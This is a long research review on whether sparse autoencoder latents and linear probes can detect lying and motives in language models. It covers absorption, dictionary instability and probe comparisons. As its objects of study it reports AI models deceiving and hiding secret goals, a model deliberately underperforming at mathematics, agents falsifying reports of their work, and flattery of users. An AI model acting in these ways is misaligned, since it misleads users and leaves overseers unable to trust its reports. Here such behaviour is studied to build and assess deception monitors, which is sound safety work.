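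The last step is ablation, because a latent can contribute to the probe's score without affecting the model's answer. If a narrower latent has absorbed the lying direction, ablating it should make the model less likely to lie. If only the lying direction is first removed from that latent, most of this effect should disappear, as it did for the latent for "short". If many latents share the information, ablating one should make little difference, while ablating them all together should make more.

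DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train a probe or ablate the secrecy latent, so all four explanations remain possible for the silent Gemma latents.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a similar procedure to a simpler kind of lie. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly about factual statements. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each decoder direction matched a published truth probe, and separately by how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's choice between the two answers. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

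Ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 percent of answers with 16 latents and 27 percent with 54. Latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and random latents changed 1 percent. When the researchers chose latents using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, with the shared latents changing 12 percent of answers and the probe-only latents 8.5 percent. Ablation did not make the model more honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

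The experiment also shows why the equation includes how strongly each latent fires. The 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe changed 6.1 percent of answers, while 16 chosen partly by how strongly they fired changed 17.6 percent.

### How a group can catch what one latent misses

When a larger dictionary splits lying into several latents, reading them together restores much of the recall that each one lacks. This also works for absorption if the group includes both the general latent and the narrower ones that have absorbed it. A group can even detect a lie when none of its latents is about lying, for example if one latent fires when a task has failed and another fires when the assistant claims it succeeded.

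| Case | Failure latent | Success latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task succeeded and the assistant reports success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The task failed and the assistant reports failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The task failed and the assistant reports success | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 1.5 would catch the lie, although each latent also fires on honest reports. But it would raise a false alarm if the assistant fixed the failure and then truthfully reported success, so it might need a third latent that fires on repairs.

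Neither latent's label would lead a researcher to try this combination, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs. Labelled lies make the search practical. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference in average strength between positive and negative examples:

score of latent i = | average of fᵢ on lies − average of fᵢ on honest text |

They keep the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and train a classifier on them. The result depends heavily on which lies are in the sample. Suppose the hypothetical dictionary from the start of this section also has a latent that fires, with strength 1, only on the 300 lies that the "lying" latent misses. If the training set contains all 10,000 lies, this latent scores 0.03, while a "lying" latent of the same strength scores 0.97. Many less useful latents could then outrank the new one. If the training set contains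 only the assistant's lies about its own work and comparable honest reports, the new latent scores 1 and the "lying" latent scores 0.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used labelled examples in this way for another hidden-role game. They looked for latents that fired differently when a model answered questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested the best ones on the game. Two latents detected deception well, although steering them did not make the model lie less. This result is much better than Secret Agenda's, which suggests that searching for latents by their labels was part of the problem there. But the test measured whether the latents could distinguish impostors from ordinary crew members. A model's role affects its instructions and plans as well as its honesty, so the latents may have detected the role rather than the deception.

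Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, built a group of latents by tracing the connections between them. They studied Qwen3-4B with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. They gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and counted a refusal to reveal it as deception. They found 112 latents that could change the outcome when steered. The two most central had labels for confidentiality and for obscuring information, similar to the secrecy latent in the Gemma dictionary.

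Suppressing the ten most common latents made the model reveal the word every time. However, strengthening the same ten also made it reveal the word in half the cases where it would otherwise have hidden it, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model. Keeping a secret on request doesn't require saying anything false, so latents that control it may not respond to lies.

### Latents compared with probes on full activations

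Anyone with enough labelled lies to choose a group of latents could also train a probe on the full activations. The usual way to compare the two is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them on detecting harmful intent. They trained detectors to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on different datasets and new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to write a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

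A linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. Groups of about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost some information. A probe trained on them scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Choosing a better group of latents could not recover that information. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

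Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, first among standard methods alone and then with SAE probes included. SAE probes did best on 14 tasks under normal conditions, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than a standard probe. Dictionary size made little difference, as one would expect if a group of latents can together capture a concept that has been split.

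*Beyond Liars' Bench* makes the comparison for lies. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma-2-27B and a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. In each case the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on the activations at the end of that exchange.

| Lie in the test | Trained on other lies: full activations | Trained on other lies: latents | Trained on the same kind of lie: full activations | Trained on the same kind of lie: latents |
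|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Switching from full activations to latents changed the probe's score by at most 0.03. Training the probe on the same kind of lie it was tested on raised the score by between 0.08 and 0.46. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the training and test examples came from the same dataset. Even so, the choice of labelled lies mattered far more than whether the probe used latents or full activations.

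Probes have since become much better at recognising kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts from 28 families of examples, in which most of the lies contradicted something earlier in the same transcript. They then tested the probes on models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The text didn't reveal which, but a probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the true ones.

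The probes' AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, but 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was truthful, did about as well, with a median AUROC across the eight models of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes. The probes target only statements that the model believes to be false, so they could miss an assistant that misleads someone with true statements.

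A probe with a high AUROC can also have poor recall when few false alarms are allowed. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979 at detecting falsified work by AI agents. It caught 56.8 percent of the agent runs that involved falsification when its threshold flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold flagged 1 percent. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of Google's Gemini, so it detected signs of falsification in another model's text. Its performance may not carry over to cases where the model being probed is the one lying.

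None of this proves that SAEs divide activations badly. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even with a perfect SAE, a small group of latents might not generalise better than a probe. A DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data, in which case a probe would learn the labellers' concept while a latent might represent the model's.

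Latents also helped find errors in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them well because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before training their final probes, which probably improved the probes.

Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where nobody can collect examples that isolate the behaviour. One such case is distinguishing a model that says what it believes from one that says what the user believes. The two give different answers only when the beliefs differ, and the people labelling the data may share the user's mistake. Without reliable labels, researchers can't train a trustworthy probe for this kind of sycophancy or use those examples to choose a group of latents. They would have to choose latents by reading each latent's label and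 testing its effects, and the latents available would depend on which dictionary they used.

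## Whether any one dictionary can be authoritative

Two researchers who study the same layer of a model with different dictionaries can disagree about which concepts it represents. A dictionary could settle the disagreement only by matching the layer's true list of units, if such a list exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls the units on such a list canonical. The list must be complete and unique, with no equally good alternative, and its units must be atomic, meaning that none divides into smaller ones.

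### Completeness and SAE stitching

To test completeness, the researchers took latents from a larger SAE, inserted them into a smaller one for the same layer, and measured the change in reconstruction error. They call this SAE stitching. Let L₀ be the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and L₁ the set taken from the larger one, with primes marking the larger SAE's strengths and directions. The stitched reconstruction is

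x̂ = αc₀ + (1 − α)c₁ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Σⱼ f′ⱼ(x) d′ⱼ, for i in L₀ and j in L₁

Here c₀ and c₁ are the two SAEs' constant offsets, and α is the share of the latents that come from the smaller SAE. The offsets are almost identical in practice, so nearly all the variation in the reconstruction comes from the two sums.

Inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one can lower or raise the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE misses a part of an activation that has length 3, a latent that supplies this part lowers the squared error from 9 to 0. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs a part of length 4, a latent that supplies it again doubles that part and raises the squared error from 0 to 16. The first kind is called a novel latent and the second a reconstruction latent.

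Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by decoder direction. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after checking which latents tended to lower the error when added alone. They then inserted the novel latents one by one. Finally, they linked each reconstruction latent to the smaller SAE's latents whose similarity to it was above the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a whole.

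The GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10 percent, closing roughly half of the gap between the two. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

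The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the researchers found novel latents at each later step they examined. Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, where n is the dictionary size:

share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. With unlimited latents it would still be 18.6 percent, but that figure is an extrapolation well beyond the sizes measured and may not hold for other methods.

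The line between novel and reconstruction latents is also somewhat arbitrary because similarity varies continuously. For example, if a smaller dictionary has a general latent for words starting with S, a larger dictionary's latent for "short" could count as novel because the two directions barely overlap, even though the "short" latent represents part of what the S latent represented.

### Composition and meta-SAEs

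Larger dictionaries can supply latents that smaller ones miss, but they also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each as a unit vector at right angles to the others. A dictionary of six latents can reconstruct a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", for a total activity of 2. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each coloured shape, can reconstruct it with "blue square" alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because its total activity is lower.

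Colour and shape are independent here, so this is not absorption. The nine-latent dictionary also generalises poorly, because it would need three more latents to add a fourth colour, while the first dictionary would need one.

In the stitching experiments, composition appeared as latents in the larger SAE that each resembled several latents in the smaller one. For example, a "blue square" latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the "blue" and "square" latents, just above the GPT-2 threshold.

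In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bart, Michael and Patrick broke such latents apart with a meta-SAE, which reconstructs another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active for each. One of the latents they decomposed was for Albert Einstein.

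| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Relativity is missing, probably because it is too rare to have a meta-latent. To check whether such decompositions make sense more generally, the researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20 percent by chance.

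The meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Shi and colleagues add that rebuilding decoder directions does not test how the model uses them. Bart and colleagues did try one informal intervention with three cities. By changing some of the meta-latents for Tokyo, they made GPT-2 favor French as the city's language and the euro as its currency, while still placing it in Japan.

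Even if the large dictionary's latents combine simpler units, the meta-latents may not be the simplest units. They closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with directions from small ordinary SAEs made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore capture information that small ones miss, but their latents combine units that small dictionaries keep separate. Bart and colleagues do not claim that meta-latents are indivisible, and would not be surprised if they were no more so than the latents of an SAE of the same size.

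### Uniqueness and the random seed

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

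Only 30 percent of latents were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent between dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to something else. A researcher with only the second dictionary would not have found the Supreme Court latent.

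The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a penalty on activity than for TopK SAEs. The stitching researchers found matches for 94 percent of latents in two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents each. The dictionaries' small size and activity penalty help explain this high rate, as does the looser test, which compared only decoder directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93 percent for a dictionary of only 15 latents.

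Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and searched all the other runs for a decoder direction similar to each latent's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. The next table compares SAE types, all with 16,384 latents. A stable latent reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and an unstable one in at most 5 percent.

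| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents. Even after 10 billion training tokens, about 8 percent of the latents in TopK SAEs were still unstable.

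An unstable latent may still carry real information. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any vector in that plane, and they still can after all three are rotated by 60 degrees within it. Each new direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match even though both sets can reconstruct the same vectors.

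Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents from one run spanned much the same part of the activation space as those from other runs, even though the individual directions differed. They mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower firing rate, still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less.

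The choice of seed therefore matters less for reconstruction than the 30 percent figure suggests. It matters more to anyone reading labels, because each label describes a single latent, and a rotated set of latents would have different labels. Unstable latents also fire less often on average, so a latent for a rare kind of lie probably depends more on the seed than one for a common topic.

### Where splitting would end

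In their 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with no size limit would find an ideal set of latents. Dorrell shows that, for the standard loss, the unlimited optimum can be a list of the training examples. Suppose two latents with directions d₁ and d₂ fire on one token at strengths a and b. A single latent that points along ad₁ + bd₂ would reconstruct the same vector with activity

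‖ad₁ + bd₂‖ < a + b

unless the two directions are identical. If latents are free, giving that token its own latent lowers the loss, and the same argument applies to every other token.

Tokens can share a latent without any loss if their activations lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant offset. Splitting therefore stops early when the data are simple. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. The penalty can also stop splitting, because no further latent can lower the loss once the error on every token is below a level set by the penalty weight. The researcher chooses that weight, and so partly determines how finely the dictionary can divide concepts.

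Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training tokens, and their simple encoders could not give each token its own latent. Still, an SAE with one latent per training token would reconstruct its training text almost perfectly and have no general latents, so the result removes one reason to expect larger dictionaries to converge on a natural set of concepts.

### Web-trained dictionaries on unfamiliar text

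A dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. The GPT-2 SAE that passed Dorrell's test on the web text it was trained on also passed on English Wikipedia. It failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, where some latents turned on only while another was active. It also failed more often when Dorrell applied it to layers further from the one it was trained on.

The failures show that a label that fits a latent on one kind of text can be wrong on another. One latent normally detects French loan words in English. On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fired. Another latent responds to islands and beaches in web text, but in code it fired on nested indentation.

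*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents than familiar ones and often have larger reconstruction errors. A researcher could treat a rise in either measure as a sign that a dictionary no longer suits the text.

Safety researchers often train a dictionary on web text and then use it on chat, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents similar to pretraining data. They then used it to analyze conversations with versions that had received further training, so both the text and the model differed from those used to train the dictionary.

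Suppose a dictionary trained on web text has a latent for text written by an AI assistant. The latent is informative on the web because such text is fairly rare there. In a set of assistant replies, it might fire on every token. Every other latent would then be active only when this one was, which is the pattern Dorrell's condition excludes. An SAE trained on those replies could put the constant part into its offset and use the latent for something else, such as distinguishing truthful from untruthful replies.

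Dorrell did not test chat, but the clean result on English Wikipedia suggests that ordinary English conversations might cause few violations. The test needs only the SAE and a sample of activations, so researchers could run it on their own chats before relying on labels from web text.

### Grounds for preferring one dictionary

Even without canonical units, one dictionary might be better than another. Ranking dictionaries by the loss that training minimises does not identify a best size, because the loss keeps falling as dictionaries get larger. The loss can also be lower for splits that have no basis in the data, as in the experiment by Makelov and colleagues.

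Even among SAEs of the same size, similar reconstructions can come from different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to those of the full run, but only 2 percent of the latents strictly matched those from the full run. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

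Stability across seeds is a better guide to whether a latent reflects the model than how well its label scores. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize this stability, and report an average similarity score of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still had labels that scored well, but few of them were stable.

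Agreement between runs can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the loss, so the same error may appear in every run. Runs can also agree because they began with identical weights. Shi and colleagues describe a design whose dictionaries appeared stable for this reason, and Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across several runs. After brief retraining, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Each latent in this dictionary has better support than one from a single run, but the method would discard a rare deception latent that appeared in only one run in ten.

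A stability score also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity between decoder directions and similarity between firing patterns can disagree completely. Two latents could have identical directions but fire on different lies, one on fraud and the other on white lies. Two others could fire on exactly the same lies and add perpendicular vectors. A third measure compares the effects of ablating each latent. If the model's output depends linearly on the activation through a matrix J, then

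similarity of effects = similarity of firing × cos(Jd, Jd′)

where d and d′ are the two decoder directions. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore have a low similarity of effects, even if their directions are the same. Perpendicular directions can still have identical effects if J maps them to the same output.

Success on a task is easier to measure, but many dictionaries can succeed. When the stitching researchers used single GPT-2 latents to classify text from eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on a similar test, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens sometimes did better than those trained on 500 million. A good score is a reason to use a dictionary for that task, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary's latents are the model's own units.

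The most relevant standard is how well the dictionary matches the model's computation. End-to-end training penalises an SAE for changing the model's output instead of only for failing to reconstruct the activation. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token, while an end-to-end SAE used two. But SAEs trained only on the output learned different latents with different seeds. Requiring them to reconstruct later layers as well made the latents stable, so the result still depended on the researchers' choice of training objective.

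### The case that models have definite units

SAEs could cause these failures even if the model has a definite set of units. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption occurs in artificial data where the true concepts are known, so absorption can't be evidence that true concepts don't exist. Dorrell likewise argues that splitting is not evidence against hierarchies inside the model, since the SAE's training loss would split a hierarchy anyway.

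Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this view into predictions. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K units, or atoms, from a fixed list, and that the atoms occur in every combination with freely varying strengths. They prove that every exact dictionary needs at least K active latents on some inputs. Any exact dictionary smaller than the true one needs at least 2K on some inputs.

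The coloured shapes seem to contradict this only because every colour and shape in that example had the same strength, which let the nine-latent dictionary use one active latent instead of two. If blue has strength 3 and square has strength 1, the "blue square" latent can't reconstruct them alone. The "blue" latent must also be active, which makes two active latents, as in the six-latent dictionary. An activity penalty would still favour the combined latent, since the total activity is √2 + 2, or about 3.41, instead of 4. A limit of two active latents would not favour it. Whether a sparsity rule favours composition therefore depends on what kind of rule it is and how tight it is.

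Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones, if researchers choose the limit on active latents well. They tested this by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. The median share was 1 percent for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity.

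The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. The next table shows how often the best latent for the prefix "a" fired on items with each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

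The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. They concluded that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting, and predicted that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too high.

These results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, while 30 percent of 131,000 is about 39,000. The set of stable latents could grow with the dictionary even if most of the added latents depended on the seed.

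The evidence for atoms is promising, but it comes from embedding models, and the paper lists the internal activations of language models as the next thing to test. The proof covers only concepts that are common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out, and an assistant's concealment of its own error probably isn't that common. Some representations may also have no atoms of this kind. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, it is unclear why any particular set of directions around the circle should be the correct one. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce such curves when they tend to occur together.

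### Maps of different scales and the missing deception latent

A pragmatic response is to stop looking for one correct dictionary. The stitching researchers recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. Bart and colleagues compare the sizes to levels of description in science, such as cells and organisms. Dictionaries of different sizes can all be accurate and still suit different tasks.

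The comparison to maps works less well for dictionaries trained with different random seeds, because two maps of the same city at the same scale should show the same streets. If the differences between seeds are mostly rotations within a shared space, they are more like different grid lines over the same streets. Such differences would be harmless for many purposes, but they would matter for the labels, because each label describes a square of the grid.

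Imperfect dictionaries are enough to support a positive claim. If a latent fires on 90 percent of a model's lies and 1 percent of comparable honest answers, it is a useful detector whether or not it appears in another dictionary. The claim that a model has no deception feature is much harder to support. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model would never lie. That check requires a complete list, which no SAE has produced.

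Training more dictionaries helps only in some cases. If a suitable latent appears in 75 percent of runs, five independent runs will all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If it appears in 5 percent of runs, five runs will all miss it 77 percent of the time, and even 45 runs will miss it about 10 percent of the time. More seeds won't produce a suitable latent if the concept is too rare for that dictionary size or the loss always divides it among other latents.

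A researcher could defend a narrower statement, for example that across five separately trained SAEs with 65,536 latents each, no latent fired on more than a tenth of 500 known lies. Others could check this and repeat the test with SAEs of a different size or with different training text. The result would not rule out that several latents detect the lies together, or that the SAEs fail to reconstruct some information about lying that only a probe on the full activations would pick up.

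## Which latent, if any, corresponds to a model's motive

Even a latent that fired on every lie a model told would not show why the model lied. An assistant that falsely reports that its code passed the tests may be trying to please the user, or it may be following an instruction to sound confident. A motive is an internal state that explains such behaviour across varied situations, including some where the model tells the truth.

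### What a motive would have to do

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates concepts, propositions and attitudes. A concept, such as rain, is only a topic. A proposition, such as "it will rain today", can be true or false. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, which a model might expect to be true, aim to make true, or suppose for the sake of argument. Latents for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew which one the model represented, they would still have to find out whether it was a goal.

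Chalmers argues that researchers can study goals without settling whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and acts to bring it to 70. This section uses "motive" in a similarly thin sense, without implying anything about consciousness.

According to Chalmers, theories of what a state represents usually rely on what the state correlates with (its information) or what it leads the system to do (its use). A latent's label comes almost entirely from information, while a motive depends mainly on use. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

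This suggests four tests. The state should be active when it influences the model's behaviour, and it should do this across many topics. Its effect should also depend on incentives: the model should act differently when a different action would achieve the goal. Altering the state should change the behaviour in the direction we would expect from the motive.

Suppose a user submits a poor essay, and the model calls it brilliant to please the user. The table compares a latent for praise with a state that represents this motive.

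| Situation | The model's reply | Latent for praise | Motive to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user hopes for praise of a poor essay | Praises it | Active | Active |
| The user hopes for praise of a poor business plan | Praises it | Active | Active |
| The user wants agreement with a mistaken medical belief | Agrees, without praise | Silent | Active |
| The user wants harsh criticism of a poor essay | Criticises it | Silent | Active |

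The praise latent tracks an act or a tone of voice, so it would also fire when an honest model praised an excellent essay. The motive can lead to behavior other than praise, including honesty, as in the last row. A latent for the motive would therefore be a poor detector of flattery. If it were equally active in flattering and frank replies, it would score zero in a ranking of latents by the difference in average strength between the two.

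### From an active deception latent to a wish to deceive

Inferring from an active deception latent that a model wants to deceive depends on at least six assumptions. Splitting and absorption affect only some of them.

| Assumption | Effect of splitting and absorption | Other ways it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The latent detects deception | Splitting may leave it with one kind, such as fraud | The label may be wrong |
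| The deception is the model's own | Splitting might help, by separating the model's own lies from stories about liars | The text may concern somebody else |
| The model represents deceiving, as opposed to refusing to deceive | Little | Both involve the same concepts |
| The model has deceiving as a goal | Little | It may be predicting or imagining deception |
| The latent influences the reply | Splitting can hide the influence of any one latent | The model may not use the latent here |
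| The same state would influence other replies | A narrow latent covers few cases, and absorption silences a broad one on some | The goal may come from a single instruction |

If each of the six assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being true when the ones above it are, the chance that all six are true is only 26 percent. A perfect dictionary might make it certain that the latent detects deception, influences the reply and would influence other replies. That would raise the chance to only 51 percent, because the other three assumptions, about whose deception it is and what attitude the model has towards it, would still be uncertain.

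A latent's label can easily suggest that a model has an attitude. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as "How are you doing?", and looked for latents that did not fire on a similar question about the weather. One of the most active was a latent for people saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. People often answer that question this way in small talk, so the latent could have fired without Claude hiding any distress. The researchers urge caution about all the latents they found this way.

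How strongly a latent fires is also a poor indicator of how much it affects the output. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues had Claude name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten latents that fired most strongly, only three were among the ten whose ablation most affected the answer. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, which did affect the answer, was only the 70th most active.

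A latent with a large effect on concealment may have little to do with a wish to deceive. In the secret-word experiment by Lim and colleagues, suppressing only two latents, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously hidden it. Other pairs from the same group of ten latents did this 46 percent of the time on average. Still, the simplest explanation for the secrecy is that the model was following the instruction to keep the word hidden.

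Splitting and absorption weaken the opposite argument much more, that a model has no wish to deceive because its deception latent is inactive. A narrower latent may be encoding the information instead, as may have happened in the Secret Agenda game. Searching a second dictionary reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because dictionaries are neither complete nor unique.

### Five places to look for the motive behind flattery

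When a model falsely praises a poor essay, a natural first candidate for its motive is a broad latent labelled "sycophancy". Chalmers doubts that such a latent must represent a concept, since sycophancy looks more like a character trait, and a model could be sycophantic without having the concept. He describes Claude's sycophancy latent as active when the model is being sycophantic, but the published examples that activate it are mostly other people's flattery, so it could represent the topic or the tone instead. One test is to give the model an honest, well-written essay about flattery at a royal court. If the latent fires as strongly on a frank review of that essay as on false praise for a poor one, it isn't the motive. The latent could also fail to fire on false praise because a narrower latent has absorbed that case.

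That narrower latent might be for praise of a user's writing. If ablating it made the model's review of an essay more honest, that would show that the latent influences the review. But if the model flatters poets and entrepreneurs through different latents, this one can't explain the whole pattern. The model might have one motive that acts through several latents, or several unrelated habits. Researchers could tell the model that the user values frankness and see whether all the latents become less active together, as they would if they had a shared cause.

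The whole family of latents would cover more situations than a single latent and would undo much of the effect of splitting, but researchers choose its members. If they group latents for praise, agreement and empathy because all three seem sycophantic, the group will generalise across topics whether or not the latents are connected in the model. An earlier state or a change in training that raises or lowers all of them would be better evidence of a connection.

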